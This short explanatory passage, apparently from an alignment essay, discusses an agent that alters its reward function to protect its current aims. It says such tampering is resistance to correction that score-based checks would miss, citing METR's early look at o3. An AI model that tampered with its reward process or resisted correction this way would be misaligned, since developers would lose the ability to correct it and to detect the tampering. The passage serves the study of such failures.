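An agent might interfere with its reward process without wanting more reward. Byrnes compares this to a person with alcoholism who takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, to protect the aims they have now. An agent that altered its reward function to protect its current aims would be resisting correction, and its score might not rise. A developer who looked only for suspiciously high scores, as METR first did with o3, would miss the tampering.
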